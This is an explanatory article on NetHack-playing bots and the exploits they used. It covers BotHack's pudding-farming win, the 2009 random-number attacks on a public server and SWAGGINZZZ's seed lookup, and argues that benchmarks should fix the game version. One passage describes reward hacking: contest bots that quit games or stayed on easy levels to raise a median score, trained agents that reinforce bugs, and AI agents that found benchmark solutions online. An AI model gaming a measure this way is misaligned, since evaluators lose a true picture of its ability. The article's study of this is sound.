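# Game bots that exploited bugs in earlier versions of NetHack, and why benchmarks freeze the game version

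## What are NetHack and its bots, and what counts as an exploit?

NetHack is a free computer game in which one character explores a dungeon full of monsters, one turn at a time. A group of volunteers called the DevTeam first released it on 28 July 1987 and still maintains it. The game grew out of Hack, which students had written in imitation of the older game Rogue. For about twenty years, hobbyists have written bots for NetHack, which are programs that play it without human input. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), a report on a contest between such programs, notes that these bots often made progress through bugs or weaknesses that the DevTeam later removed. Judging how good a bot is therefore requires knowing which release of NetHack it played.

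The player begins by choosing a role, such as Valkyrie, Wizard or Tourist, and a race, such as human or dwarf. The game then generates a new dungeon. On the standard text screen of 24 lines by 80 columns, an @ stands for the player's character, letters stand for monsters and a dollar sign stands for gold. The bottom two lines show hit points, hunger, dungeon level and other status information. Most commands take one or two keystrokes, as Raymond and Stephenson (2026) explain in *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace*, the official manual. Much of what happens is random, including whether a blow lands. The character needs to eat, so waiting uses up food. Death is permanent, and the player must start again on the first level of a different dungeon.

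To win, a character must fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back up and offer it to their god. Players call this ascension. It involves getting through around fifty levels, completing a quest and collecting a set of special items. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and most games end long before that. According to *The November NetHack Tournament*, a page on the players' online encyclopedia NetHackWiki, 281 people entered the yearly contest in 2025. They played 13,823 games and won 330, about one in 42.

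### Score and winning

NetHack also keeps a score, using rules listed on NetHackWiki. Killing a monster earns four times its experience points, and identifying an unknown potion by drinking it earns 10 points. When the game ends, each gold piece above the starting sum adds a point (less a tenth if the character died), each level of depth below the first adds 50, and each level beyond the twentieth adds another 1,000, up to a limit of 10,000. Winning with the character's starting alignment (lawful, neutral or chaotic) intact doubles the total. Valuables in the winner's pack then add more.

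A careful player can avoid nearly all of these points and still win, and some experts do it for sport. They kill nothing, identify items only in ways that earn no points, change alignment to avoid the doubling, and drop their treasure before the final offering. They cannot avoid the points for depth, because the Amulet is on level 45 or deeper. The smallest possible winning score is therefore 50 × 44 for depth plus the full 10,000, or 12,200. (In the older release 3.4.3 the minimum was 24,400.) Hambro and colleagues calculated an average score of 6.98 million from 20,000 human wins. A few enormous scores can raise an average a lot, so the typical win may well be lower.

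A losing game can also outscore a winning one. In the 2021 contest no bot came close to winning, yet the best bot scored more than 30,000 in one in twenty of its Valkyrie games, well over twice the smallest winning score. Players have long distrusted score for reasons like this. NetHackWiki's *Z-score* describes an alternative that ranks players by how many different roles they have won with, on the grounds that score "is not a reliable measure of ability".

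### Public servers and the releases that matter

Anyone can run NetHack at home, but many players prefer a public server, which they reach over the internet and which publishes everyone's results. The best known is nethack.alt.org (NAO), one of the oldest servers and by far the most popular, according to NetHackWiki's *nethack.alt.org*. NAO records every game and lets other people watch live.

A win on a public server is easier to believe than one at home. At home, a player can copy the saved game and restore it after dying, start the game in wizard mode, a debugging mode that grants almost any item on request, or alter the program itself. On a server, file permissions prevent players from restoring saved games or using wizard mode, and only the operator can change the program. Some programmers also link their bots directly into the game's code so that the bots don't have to read a screen.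 The developers of TAEB, a NetHack bot that reads the screen, decided against linking because they wanted it to play in tournaments on public servers. A June 2009 post on their blog warned that careless linking can change the game's mechanics or give the bot information that a player should not have. A bot that connects to someone else's server through an ordinary terminal cannot gain an advantage that way.

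The guarantee has limits. According to NetHackWiki's *Cheating*, a player may still be able to abuse the random number generator, the formula behind the game's dice rolls, on a server whose operator has not specifically patched it. Operators also add their own fixes and interface changes, according to NetHackWiki's *Public server*, so a server's copy of a release may differ from the DevTeam's.

Six releases matter for the history of bots. The dates come from NetHack DevTeam's *Announcements*.

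- 3.4.3, 8 December 2003. This was a bug-fix release, and among the things it removed was what the NetHack DevTeam called a "gold-in-shop-container cheat". It then stayed the current version for twelve years.
- 3.6.0, 7 December 2015. The NetHack DevTeam returned after its long break with a release that took up several significant changes from variants, the separate games that other programmers had built from NetHack's code.
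- 3.6.1, 27 April 2018. The NetHack DevTeam counted more than 500 gameplay changes and expected this to be the last official release of the 3.6 line. Six more followed.
- 3.6.6, 8 March 2020. Chiefly a security fix, according to NetHack DevTeam's *NetHack 3.6.6 released* (2020). The 2021 contest used this release, through the NetHack Learning Environment, a research version of the game that lets programs play it and receive scores.
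- 3.6.7, 16 February 2023. Another security fix. NetHackWiki's *NetHack 3.6.7* lists no new gameplay features.
- 5.0.0, 2 May 2026. LWN's *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026) reports more than 3,100 fixes and changes. Saved games from earlier versions do not work with it. While it was in development the DevTeam numbered it 3.7, and older documents use that name.

### How a bot plays: TAEB and Saiph

Two hobby projects shaped the early work. TAEB, the Tactical Amulet Extraction Bot, dates from 2007 to 2009 and is a framework on which other people can build bots. Saiph, a C++ program whose development Vidar Wahlberg led, also played on NAO. Its name stands for "AI Playing netHack" preceded by any suitable word beginning with S, such as "Stupid" or "Superior" (Wahlberg, O'Rear and colleagues, *saiph*). The two projects shared contributors, and their successor, BotHack, was the framework behind the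 first bot to win the game, in January 2015. Alex Smith, who worked on TAEB, and Patric Mueller, who contributed to Saiph, both joined the DevTeam in July 2016.

The TAEB DevTeam, a separate group from NetHack's, divided the bot's work among several components. One handles the connection to the game. A second, the screen scraper, identifies what the characters on the terminal represent, such as a monster or the number of hit points. A third stores this information as a model of the levels, the inventory and the character's condition. A decision-making component picks an action each turn, and the framework converts it into keystrokes. Reading the screen is error-prone. When the network delayed part of a screen update, the lower half of the screen arrived black. TAEB treated the black area as solid rock, identified the level as unexplored, and corrupted its own map of the dungeon.

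The decision-maker can be very simple. In notes to *TAEB::AI::Demo*, a teaching example, Moore suggests as an exercise a rule that makes the bot scratch "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares off many monsters, when its hit points fall below half. Smith and Stefan O'Rear's Planar, another decision-maker for TAEB, was much more elaborate. It assigned a number to each of the character's resources and each danger it faced. Smith's example is a hungry character with a corpse to eat, a nymph to the west who steals items and a golem to the east who hits hard. Planar first estimated how soon each monster could reach each square. It then used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the route with the lowest total penalty, to calculate the penalty for reaching each square. Next it ran the same algorithm over plans, so that "kill the golem" became a step towards "eat the corpse". After each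 action it checked the result, and it put off retrying plans that had failed for no known reason. It also watched for the classic failure of NetHack bots, walking back and forth forever between two equally attractive plans.

Planar's best score was 34,179. The character died early in the dungeon when it walked, blind and without gloves, over the corpse of a cockatrice, a monster that is deadly to touch. A bot made of hand-written rules has only the knowledge its authors put in, and this one had no rule about that danger.

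AutoAscend, the best rule-based entry in 2021, followed the same general scheme. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score. The actions were moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in any of eight directions, plus writing "Elbereth" and waiting. Such bots are often called symbolic, in contrast to neural bots, which learn their behaviour through training.

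### What an exploit acts on, and who finds it

An exploit is the use of a bug or other unintended weakness to gain progress or score. This definition is broad, so it helps to distinguish exploits by what they act on.

Some exploits rely on a weak rule. The code works as its programmers intended, but the rule puts no limit on the rewards. In pudding farming, the standard example, the player splits a black pudding again and again and kills the copies for items, sacrifices and experience.

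A flaw in the code is different, because the program does something its programmers never intended. In one bug, bringing a statue with gold inside it to life produced too much gold, and a player could repeat this indefinitely. A player called Berry used it in the Junethack tournament to win with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the largest number that a signed 64-bit variable can hold. Predictable random numbers are also a flaw of this kind, and SWAGGINZZZ, a bot from 2019, relied on them.

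Other exploits use the software that hosts the game rather than the game's own code. NetHack saves the game when a player's connection drops, and some players have disconnected on purpose, for instance to get out of a hole they had just dug. Copying saved games at home is an exploit of the same kind. The organisers of the 2021 contest guarded against such attacks by running each bot and the game in separate containers, so a bot could send keystrokes but could not access the game or the scoring code.

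Finally, a bot or its author can aim at the score itself. The 2021 contest ranked entries first by number of ascensions, then by median score over thousands of games. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. Adding points to a game already above the median doesn't raise the median, and the evaluation had a time limit, so some entries ended a game once it had passed a certain score. Others kept their characters on the top levels, where the monsters are weaker. That probably contributed to the many deaths by starvation, since characters that don't explore run out of food. Hambro and colleagues concluded that many teams had given up progress into the dungeon to raise their scores.

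None of that required a bug. It is usually called reward exploitation, or reward hacking, which means raising the measured result in a way that the designers of the measure did not intend. The *leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, describes it as succeeding without showing the ability that the task was meant to measure. The maintainers score such a run as zero, but they remove a whole submission for cheating. By their test, whether pudding farming counts as reward exploitation depends on the purpose of the measurement. A farmed win is good evidence that a program can win NetHack by any means the game allows, but it overstates the program's ability to cope with the dangers of the whole dungeon.

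Exploits also differ in who finds them. A symbolic bot's programmer finds an exploit by playing, or by reading the source code or NetHackWiki, and writes it into the program, where anyone can look it up. A neural bot finds one by accident, because its training algorithm strengthens any behaviour that raised the reward, whether or not the behaviour relies on a bug. The exploit may then go unnoticed among millions of numerical settings. But the bot has to come across the exploit during training first, which is unlikely if the reward comes only after a long chain of exact moves. A language model may already have seen the exploit described in its training text, and it may also look for a new one during the task. The most common loophole that Terminal-Bench's maintainers reported was agents finding the solutions on the internet.

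### When players call it cheating

Players disagree about whether it is cheating to use a tactic that the game permits but its developers did not intend. On NetHackWiki's page about cheating, they sort tactics from fair to "definitely cheating". Writing "Elbereth" and identifying items by their shop prices are fair. Farming is "dubious". Critics think it goes against the spirit of the game, while defenders answer that nothing in the game forbids it and that it does not guarantee a win. Exploiting a bug is "probably cheating", though discovering one is not. Restoring copied saves and abusing the random number generator are "definitely cheating".

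Tournament organisers set different limits. The November Nethack Tournament's *Tournament FAQ* allows "anything within the normal execution of NetHack", including farming and the abuse of program bugs. It forbids abuse of the random number generator and bots, defined as any system that evaluates the state of the game and makes decisions automatically, but players may paste in a prepared list of commands. Junethack's *Rules* permit bots, pudding farming and well-known bugs such as gold duplication. The Junethack staff count it as cheating to exploit weak random numbers or bugs that corrupt memory, or to disconnect to keep a death out of the logs.

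People disagree about whether NetHack's rules are set by the program or by the developers' intentions. On the first view, anything the program lets a player do is legal, including exploiting bugs, while on the second, exploiting a bug is unfair. The DevTeam's record does not settle the question, since it has acted against the most extreme kinds of farming but left farming in general alone. The wiki and both tournaments all object to predicting random numbers, perhaps because a player who does so is no longer playing against the dungeon. Junethack's rules would allow a bot that farms puddings. The November tournament would ban it for being a bot, but would let a human farm puddings.

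## How did a bot first win NetHack?

The first bot to win NetHack was BotHack, which Jan Krajíček wrote for his master's thesis at Charles University in Prague. It won with the help of pudding farming. Players had argued for years on the game's newsgroup about whether a bot could win. According to NetHackWiki's *Bot*, most of these discussions concluded that it was possible in theory but tremendously difficult. Rogue and Angband, two similar games with random dungeons, already had bots that won regularly, so chance alone was not the obstacle. NetHack also requires long-term decisions, such as which branch of the dungeon to explore first and when to leave the upper levels. Krajíček (2015), in *Framework pro implementaci botů pro hru NetHack* ("NetHack Bot Framework"), attributed earlier bots' troubles to the game's size and difficulty and to its text console.

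Like TAEB, BotHack is a framework that other people can build on. Krajíček wrote it in Clojure, a language that runs on the Java platform, and other programmers can write bots for it in Java. It also plays through an ordinary terminal connection, as TAEB does, so it can use public servers.

Krajíček, under the account name krajj7, recorded the bot's progress as a list of dated milestones in *BotHack*, the project's repository. Some milestones describe ordinary games, and others describe games in wizard mode, where Krajíček could give the character equipment it had not earned. A character going down through the dungeon passes the Oracle, Medusa's island and the Castle, in that order, before reaching Gehennom, the game's hell. Minetown is a settlement in a side branch of the dungeon.

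| Date of milestone | Conditions | How far the bot got |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2014 | Ordinary game | Ran blindly round the first level until it starved |
| 14 June 2014 | Ordinary game | Reached Minetown or the Oracle, where it usually died |
| 22 June 2014 | Wizard mode, boosted character | Reached Medusa's lair |
| 22 September 2014 | Wizard mode, equipment supplied | Passed Medusa and the Castle and went down through Gehennom |
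| 23 October 2014 | Wizard mode, overpowered equipment supplied | Won |
| 27 December 2014 | Ordinary game | Reached the Castle fairly regularly; best game ended in Gehennom |
| 25 January 2015 | Ordinary game, pudding farming added | Won |
| 22 June 2015 | Junethack tournament, slightly modified versions | Won as a Samurai and as a Knight |

### How BotHack worked

The project began in March 2014 with a terminal emulator, a program that receives the game's screen as a player's terminal would. Ten days later, a short script could navigate NAO's menu and start a game. The 17 April version of the bot could read the game's messages but had no code to interpret them. It wandered until it was starving, then prayed for food repeatedly until the character's god killed it.

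A bot playing over a network also has to know when the game has finished drawing the screen. TAEB had corrupted its own maps by reading half-drawn screens. BotHack avoided this by exchanging extra messages with the server. This made each move slower, but Krajíček found it very reliable.

By 25 May 2014 the framework could turn the characters on the screen into a model of the level's layout. Krajíček then added monster tracking and shop recognition so that the bot could avoid shopkeepers and other peaceful characters. In July he adapted data from Saiph on every type of monster. Some monsters look identical on the screen, such as the dwarf king and the far more dangerous mind flayer, so BotHack used the game's look command to tell them apart.

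It found the shortest route with A*, a standard method that saves work by trying the most promising squares first. Krajíček built a navigation system on top of this. A bot could set a particular branch or special level as its destination and either explore everything on the way or hurry. If the bot had not yet found the branch, the system searched the levels where the entrance might be. It could find hidden doors, deal with boulders in the way, dig with a pick-axe and use levitation to cross water. In Gehennom it automatically marked the traps and secret doors of the demons' lairs on its map, because they are the same in every game.

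Items were harder, because NetHack hides what most magical items do. Players see only what an unknown wand is made of, and the effect that goes with each material changes from game to game. They can rule out some types of item by the shop price, and engraving with some wands produces a message that helps identify them.

BotHack collected the same clues and passed them to core.logic, a logic programming library that finds every answer consistent with the facts and rules it is given. For an unidentified item, the library returned only the types that fitted all the observations. Walking through a shop was enough to identify useful items such as the scroll of identify. Some items, such as the polished silver shield, which is always a shield of reflection, needed no deduction. The tables of item properties came largely from TAEB.

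The bot also needed to fight cautiously. On 14 November 2014, ten days before item identification worked, Krajíček introduced a version meant for ordinary games. It relied heavily on "Elbereth" when in trouble and avoided hitting floating eyes, which paralyse a character who touches them. It also took armour from dwarves and dipped a sword into fountains to get the magical sword Excalibur. By 6 December it could solve every level of Sokoban, a branch of boulder-pushing puzzles with a prize at the end, even when monsters interrupted it.

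The wizard-mode win in October came before most of this. Krajíček gave the character overpowered equipment at the start and then left the bot alone. The bot used no debugging commands itself, gathered all the special items needed to win, and harmed no peaceful characters on the way. The recording lasts an hour and 42 minutes. BotHack could therefore already find its way through the whole game if its character was strong enough to survive.

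In ordinary games the bot's character was not strong enough to win. The late December version finished the quest and cleared many levels of Gehennom, including the tower of Vlad, a vampire who holds one of the special items. Then the demon lord Orcus summoned a stronger demon lord, Demogorgon, who killed the character. Krajíček called this version the most successful NetHack bot written so far. Twenty-nine days later he reported that he had added pudding farming and that the bot had won.

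### How pudding farming worked

A black pudding is a slow, mindless blob that divides when someone hits it with iron. Players exploited this long before BotHack. According to NetHackWiki's *Pudding farming*, a 1993 newsgroup post discussed farming the related brown pudding, and a 2006 guide was titled *How to Raise the Perfect Pudding*. A typical farm in release 3.4.3 worked as follows.

1. The player obtained a pudding. Black puddings rarely appear by themselves, but kicking a sink has about a one in fifteen chance of bringing one up, as NetHackWiki's *Black pudding* explains. Each sink produces at most one. The kick can also summon a demon that removes the character's armour.
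2. The player prepared the place. The usual choice was a dead-end corridor one square wide, dug with a pick-axe, so that only one pudding at a time could reach the character. "Elbereth" on the character's own square kept monsters from attacking. An altar under the puddings allowed the player to sacrifice corpses without moving them.
3. The player hit the pudding with a weak iron weapon, and it divided.
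4. The player gave the puddings time to heal, then hit them again.
5. Once there were plenty, the player began killing them and kept a few alive as breeding stock.

The code that handles a player's blows in release 3.4.3, reproduced in NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/uhitm.c*, shows why this could go on forever. After subtracting the damage, the game splits the pudding if it has more than one hit point left and the character was holding the iron weapon rather than throwing it. A pudding whose powers the player has cancelled by magic does not split. Each of the two puddings gets half of the remaining hit points, but both keep the original's maximum, according to NetHackWiki's *Division*, so each can heal back to full strength and divide again. Gremlins also multiply, but their maximum halves along with their hit points, so each generation is weaker than the last.

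The weapon had to be weak because a strong one kills the puddings before they divide many times. If a pudding has 40 hit points and the weapon removes one per hit, the first hit leaves 39, and the pudding divides into one of 20 and one of 19. The next hit on the 20 leaves 19, which divides into 10 and 9, and so on. If the player kills them all and none of them heal, the original pudding produces 16 kills. With a weapon that removes ten points per hit, it produces only four. Farmers therefore used a dagger with its enchantment reduced to −3, which the puddings' acid then corroded. Players called such a weapon a "Puddingbane".

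Because puddings heal, those 16 kills could become an unlimited number. Farming was slow at first, because a farmer had to wait for the first few puddings to heal and could easily kill them by hurrying. Later there were often too many puddings, and expert farmers could fill entire levels with them.

NetHack limits how many monsters of one species it creates. A species becomes extinct when it reaches the limit, and any surviving black puddings then stopped dividing. Division did not count towards the limit, so a farm could not exhaust its own supply. In a 2006 newsgroup discussion, some players suggested counting divisions. Others wanted puddings to grow stronger as the player killed more of them, or wanted divided puddings to leave nothing behind. Version 3.4.3 included none of these changes.

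### What a farm produced

NetHack 3.4.3 had separate rules for whether a dead monster left an item and whether it left a corpse, and both appear in NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/mon.c*. A dead monster had a one-in-six chance of leaving an item, even if it had come from dividing. Large monsters, including black puddings, always left a corpse. The game also deleted most of the heavier items that monsters smaller than a human would have dropped, so farmers preferred black puddings to the smaller brown ones.

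Suppose a farmer kills 600 black puddings, which can be done without leaving one corridor. The puddings leave 600 corpses and an average of 100 random items, usually between about 80 and 120. Killing a pudding of the ordinary level earns 221 experience points, so the farm earns 132,600. Each experience point adds four points to the score, so the farm adds 530,400, more than twenty times the smallest winning score in 3.4.3.

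The corpses were useful as sacrifices and as food. A character who sacrifices fresh corpses on an altar of the right god can receive powerful weapons as gifts and can pray for help more often. Eating a black pudding corpse gives a two in nine chance of gaining resistance to poison, and the same chance for cold and for electric shock. After eating ten corpses over time, a character has about a 92% chance of being resistant to poison.

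Most of the items are ordinary, since the game chooses them in the same way as the items it scatters on the floor, but farming produced so many that rare ones turned up reliably. According to NetHackWiki, a farmer could have as many amulets of life saving as they liked, although these amulets, which bring a dead character back to life, are normally extremely rare. Farmers could also get more of the kinds of items they wanted by choosing where to farm. Gehennom gave more weapons, armour, wands, rings and amulets, while the levels above it were better for potions, scrolls and spellbooks.

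A long farming session brought even larger rewards, including plenty of magic lamps and smoky potions and perhaps a few wands of wishing, according to NetHackWiki's *Expert pudding farming*. The lamps and potions can release a genie who grants a wish, which produces almost any item the player names. Six hundred kills would probably not be enough for a wand of wishing, but they would considerably improve an average character's equipment. Krajíček had supplied roughly this improvement by hand in the wizard-mode game.

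Critics objected that pudding farming made the game's rarest items common. Others thought the tedium was punishment enough, and one player joked that the DevTeam's savage penalty for pudding farming was having to do it. Boredom did limit how much human players farmed, but it doesn't limit a program.

### Scripts and the 2003 score overflow

Players automated farming more than a decade before BotHack. A simple Perl script did the dullest work, which was offering the corpses, praying and clearing messages off the screen. An even simpler method, which needed no program, was to paste a long list of commands into the NetHack window for the game to carry out in order. A typical list repeats "attack to the left" many times, with an occasional look at the pudding's square, and ends by saving the game.

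A pasted list cannot react to anything, so players had the game interrupt it. Some servers had added an option, absent from the standard release, to hide chosen messages or pause the game when they appeared. A farmer could hide the routine lines about hitting and dividing puddings and have the game pause when the character became hungry, began turning into slime or hit something with a dangerous defence. Players still had to handle other accidents themselves. For example, a monster might pick up a wand of digging and blast a hole under the pile of treasure, scattering it over the levels below. Long farms also strained the servers. NAO had trouble displaying hundreds of pages of items on one square and sometimes corrupted the saved game, so the expert guide advises farmers to save often.

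A player called eit_brad was the first to use pasted commands for a record score, in the annual /dev/null/nethack tournament in November 2003. On 1 December, the organisers congratulated eit_brad on having "overflowed NetHack's scoring variable" and said the feat had forced them to rethink what a trophy should be for. The game stored the score as a signed 32-bit number, so a score above 2,147,483,647 wrapped around and became negative.

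At 884 points for each ordinary black pudding, a player would need about 2.4 million kills to pass the limit, or half as many if a win then doubled the total. November has about 2.6 million seconds, so if the points came from puddings alone, eit_brad must have killed one every second or two for the whole month. Valuables in a winner's pack also count, so the real number of kills may have been much lower, but even then nobody could have typed the commands by hand.

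In NetHack 3.6.0, the DevTeam tried to stop scores from wrapping, but NetHackWiki's *Integer overflow* notes that the fix relies on arithmetic whose result the C language leaves undefined, so it may not work everywhere.

Players have since found other monsters to farm for score. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (Thacker, 2026) describes farming krakens in NetHack 5.0 after a patch blocked an earlier plan. Thacker wished for magic markers and used them to write cursed scrolls of genocide, which summon a chosen monster instead of wiping it out. The character carried 603 of these scrolls at one point. Killing the krakens raised the score of the account, rez0bot, to 29,926,212 points and put it first on NAO's leaderboard for that release.

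These methods gave the player a high score but could not play the rest of the game. A person had to bring the character to a suitable place, find a pudding and set up the farm before pasting in the commands. BotHack had to do all of this without help, then leave the farm and finish the game.

### How much the win owed to farming

The milestones are good evidence that farming was decisive. In October, BotHack won with a character that Krajíček had equipped by hand. In December, with a character it had equipped itself, it completed the quest and got far into Gehennom before dying. Farming provides better equipment, more experience and, with luck, a spare life. Krajíček reported the farming and the win in a single sentence.

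This before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of farming, because Krajíček kept developing the bot during those 29 days and may have fixed other weaknesses. The December death was also a single game, and a bot that reached the Castle fairly regularly might eventually have won without a farm. Running the January version for several hundred games with farming and several hundred without it, on the same release, would show how much farming helped.

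Farming also can't be the whole explanation, because earlier bots could have used it too. The method was public, and it worked in the release that was current throughout the active years of TAEB and Saiph, yet neither bot won. To benefit from a farm, a bot has to survive long enough to set one up, then complete the quest, collect the special items and carry the Amulet back to the top. BotHack could already do nearly all of this in wizard mode three months earlier. The win most plausibly required both the navigation and the farm.

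The repository lists three wins but not how many games BotHack played, so its win rate is hard to judge. Human entrants in the 2025 November tournament won about one game in 42. Three wins would beat that rate if BotHack played 30 games but not if it played 3,000, so they do not show how it compared with a typical entrant. The two wins in June make it unlikely that the first was just luck with an unusually easy dungeon. The June versions of the bot differed only slightly from the original, and they won with two different roles, each with its own starting equipment and quest.

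The bot almost certainly won in release 3.4.3, which had been the DevTeam's latest official release for eleven years and fully allowed pudding farming. But the milestones do not list the release, and public servers did not all run the same game. A 2014 MetaFilter post, *But wait...your medallion begins to glow*, reported that at least one was running a leaked development build. It is also unclear which server BotHack won on. NetHackWiki lists acehack.de, while the repository links to a record of the game on nethack.xd.cm, whose administrators had been hosting the bot. Even if the game was the official 3.4.3, the server's operators may have added their own patches.

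Release 3.6.0 made pudding farming useless on 7 December 2015, less than eleven months after BotHack's win, so the bot could no longer win in the same way on the current version.

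## How did players and bots predict the game's random numbers?

Release 3.6.0 ended pudding farming but left another weakness in place. NetHack's random numbers come from a formula, and a player who works out the formula's starting value can predict every later roll. Such a player can get better equipment without killing 600 puddings, because drinking from a fountain occasionally grants a wish and the player can calculate which drink will do it. Players demonstrated this on NAO in 2009. Ten years later, SWAGGINZZZ used the same weakness to win there in just over seven minutes.

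### Seeds and generators

The formula is a pseudorandom number generator, which produces numbers that look random but are not. The generator stores a value called its state. Each time the game needs a random number, the generator calculates a new state from the old one and derives the number from the new state. The seed sets the first state and nothing else enters the calculation, so the same seed always gives the same numbers in the same order.

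For example, a toy generator might multiply its state by 5, add 3, divide by 16 and keep the remainder as its new state. Starting from 7, the states are 6, 1, 8, 11 and 10. The generator turns each state into a roll of a six-sided die by dividing it by 6, keeping the remainder and adding 1, which gives 1, 2, 3, 6 and 5. These rolls look haphazard, but anyone who starts from 7 will get them again. The toy has only sixteen possible starting states, or seeds, so an observer who sees a 1 and then a 2 can try them all. Only 7 fits, so the observer knows that 3, 6 and 5 come next.

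NetHack 3.4.3 made its rolls in much the same way. The game took a large number from the operating system's generator, divided it by the number of sides and kept the remainder, as NetHackWiki's *Source:NetHack 3.4.3/src/rnd.c* shows. The same sequence of numbers decided how hard a minotaur hit, which potion was purple-red and whether a fountain granted a wish, according to *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009), a post on the TAEB bot project's blog.

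Two games with the same seed stay identical only while both players press the same keys. If one player casts a spell and the other swings a sword, the games use up different quantities of random numbers, and a difference of even one number quickly makes them different games. A developer of Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a similar dungeon game, compares the seed to a code book, saying that a player needs both the right book and the right place in it to decode the game.

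NetHack used the current time as its seed, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. RogueBasin's *Random number generator*, a guide for people who write similar games, calls this the simplest and most common choice. Each game normally gets a new seed this way, but two games that start in the same second get the same one. Players could check this by typing "nethack" in two terminal windows, pressing Enter in both at almost the same moment and choosing the same character. Both games then had the same map and character statistics.

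Players could also set the clock on their own computers. ais523 and dwangoAC did so for a tool-assisted run, which players plan in detail using software. The start time determined several things essential to a fast win before they could influence the generator. They won in 2,071 turns, when the unassisted record was 2,130.

### The 2009 attacks on NAO

Players can control the seed at home, but that proves little. They value wins on public servers more because cheating is harder there, and predictable random numbers threatened that value. The TAEB post, which NetHackWiki attributes to a player called Sartak, describes how Sartak put a wand of wishing on the first level of a game on NAO, a public server.

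1. Sartak changed a local copy of NetHack so that the start time became an option. The copy could then create the game that would begin at any chosen second.
2. The copy generated thousands of first levels, for one second after another, until one contained a wand of wishing. A day offers 86,400 different seconds to try.
3. The server's clock did not agree exactly with Sartak's. To measure the difference, Sartak started a game on the server, then generated local games for that second and the seconds around it until one had the same map and statistics.
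4. Sartak started a game on the server at the chosen second.

Only the last step could go wrong, because the game had to start within the right second. The method worked three times in one day on an account called WowDeath. Each time, the character died on the first level by kicking a wand of wishing. Sartak wrote that these games were demonstrations and that the method played no part in any real win.

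Finding the server's clock this way also let the player run a local copy that matched the server game. Sartak could try moves in the copy first, then decide whether to repeat them on the server. The copy could also be modified to reveal the whole map and identify every item. Sartak had learned of this method from a player called switch, who asked Sartak to start a game and wait, then said that the gold in the corner of the room amounted to 70 pieces. Switch had found the seed and looked at the pile in a copy.

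NAO administrator paxed responded by changing how the server chose the seed. According to NetHackWiki's *Random number generator*, the server now read the seed from /dev/urandom, the operating system's source of unpredictable bytes. Players could no longer get the game they wanted by starting at a particular second.

Players could still work out the seed after the game had begun, as the observer of the toy generator did. A player called Adeon wrote code that did this on NAO. Most events in NetHack are poor evidence of the seed because monster movement and other events use up an unknown number of random numbers every turn. Adeon therefore needed an action that had a visible random effect but took no game time. The TAEB post compares Adeon's method to an earlier exploit that involved naming items after artifacts, the game's unique magical objects.

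A few observations are enough to identify the seed if the set of possible seeds is small. Suppose there are 2^32 seeds, about 4.3 billion, and each observation is as informative as one roll of a six-sided die. Each roll rules out about five-sixths of the remaining seeds. Fifteen rolls have 6^15 possible outcomes, about 470 billion, which is more than 100 for each seed, so usually only the true seed will match all fifteen.

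After learning the seed, Adeon could also repeat the same free action to use up random numbers without advancing the game, discarding every number that would not produce a wish before drinking from the fountain. NetHackWiki's *Notable players* reports hundreds of wishes in a row. The recordings date from 28 February 2009.

The TAEB post, dated 2 March, proposed replacing the seed at regular intervals, for example after every 100 random numbers. The new seeds had to be truly random, since a player could predict seeds that came from another formula. An update the next day reported that paxed had made this change on NAO as well. According to NetHackWiki, the unpredictable seed was introduced after Adeon's demonstration, but according to the post, written within days of the events, Adeon's attack still worked after that fix.

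Frequent reseeding protects the game even if a player identifies a seed. A fast enough program might do so, because fifteen informative rolls fit easily within 100 numbers. But it could then predict only the few dozen numbers left before the next reseeding, far fewer than it would need to plan a whole game.

Readers of the post suggested other defences. The first recommended truly random seeds and ISAAC, a stronger generator. Another proposed that all games on a server draw on one shared sequence, so that other players' moves would constantly shift a player's place in it. A third pointed out that a cryptographically strong generator with a secret seed would be enough, without much true randomness. The supply of true randomness was too limited to use for every roll, because a computer collects it slowly, from sources such as tiny variations in timing, and about fifty people playing on one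 server would have exhausted it.

Operators could also install a stronger generator. The NetHack Patch Database, a collection of player-made changes to the game, includes one that builds random numbers from the encryption standard AES and the hash function SHA256. The patch's description recommends it to operators who do not want players to crack the default generator. According to RogueBasin, the security of random numbers is irrelevant to the vast majority of developers of similar games. NetHack was an exception because its players cared so much about public wins.

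### How SWAGGINZZZ found its seed

Four players, Aransentin, Breggan, Hampe and Pellsson, built SWAGGINZZZ. According to pellsson in *SWAGGINZZZ*, they wanted a single game to rank first on NAO for highest score, fewest turns and shortest real time. They later dropped the score goal because it would have taken about 2,000 extra wishes for dilithium crystals, the game's most valuable gems, and they did not want to burden the server with that much input.

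On NAO, which ran on Linux, NetHack 3.6.1 took its random numbers from the system's standard generator, which uses a 32-bit seed. That allows 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) different games for any one kind of character. To identify a game's seed, the team needed something visible at the start that differed from seed to seed.

They chose a Tourist because Tourists start with many random belongings. These include between 1 and 1,000 gold pieces, a varying number of darts, six kinds of food and a camera with a random number of charges. The character's starting attributes, such as strength, are random too. The gold alone would narrow 4.3 billion seeds to roughly 4.3 million, and the other details were enough to identify a single seed.

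The simplest plan was to start a local game with each seed in turn until one matched. The team estimated that this would take weeks on average. At 1,000 games per second, for example, trying every seed would take about 50 days. They were trying to set a speed record, so they did the work in advance.

For every seed, a modified copy of NetHack created a neutral human female Tourist. It then condensed her belongings and attributes into a short code called a hash. Much of this work ran on rented Amazon machines with 72 processor cores each. The table linking each hash to its seed took up about 100 GB, or roughly 23 bytes per seed, and sorting it took a few hours.

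Looking up a hash in a sorted table takes almost no time. The program compares it with the hash in the middle of the table, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Halving 2^32 entries 32 times leaves one, so the search takes at most 32 steps.

### How it won

Once the team had the seed, they considered saving the game on NAO, planning a perfect route at leisure and then loading the game again. This was impossible because NetHack chose a new seed each time a player loaded a game, so they had to find the route while the character waited on the server.

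A person played the opening on the local copy and looked for a fountain next to a wall. If the character died, the person started again with the same seed. The search went badly, and the fountain was on the second level, so the character on NAO stood still for about six minutes. After the character reached the fountain, the bot played by itself.

The bot got its wishes from the fountain and used the wall to control the random number generator. Each time the character tried to walk into the wall, the game drew a random number but no game time passed, so the bot could skip unfavourable numbers by bumping into it repeatedly. Adeon's free action had served the same purpose ten years earlier.

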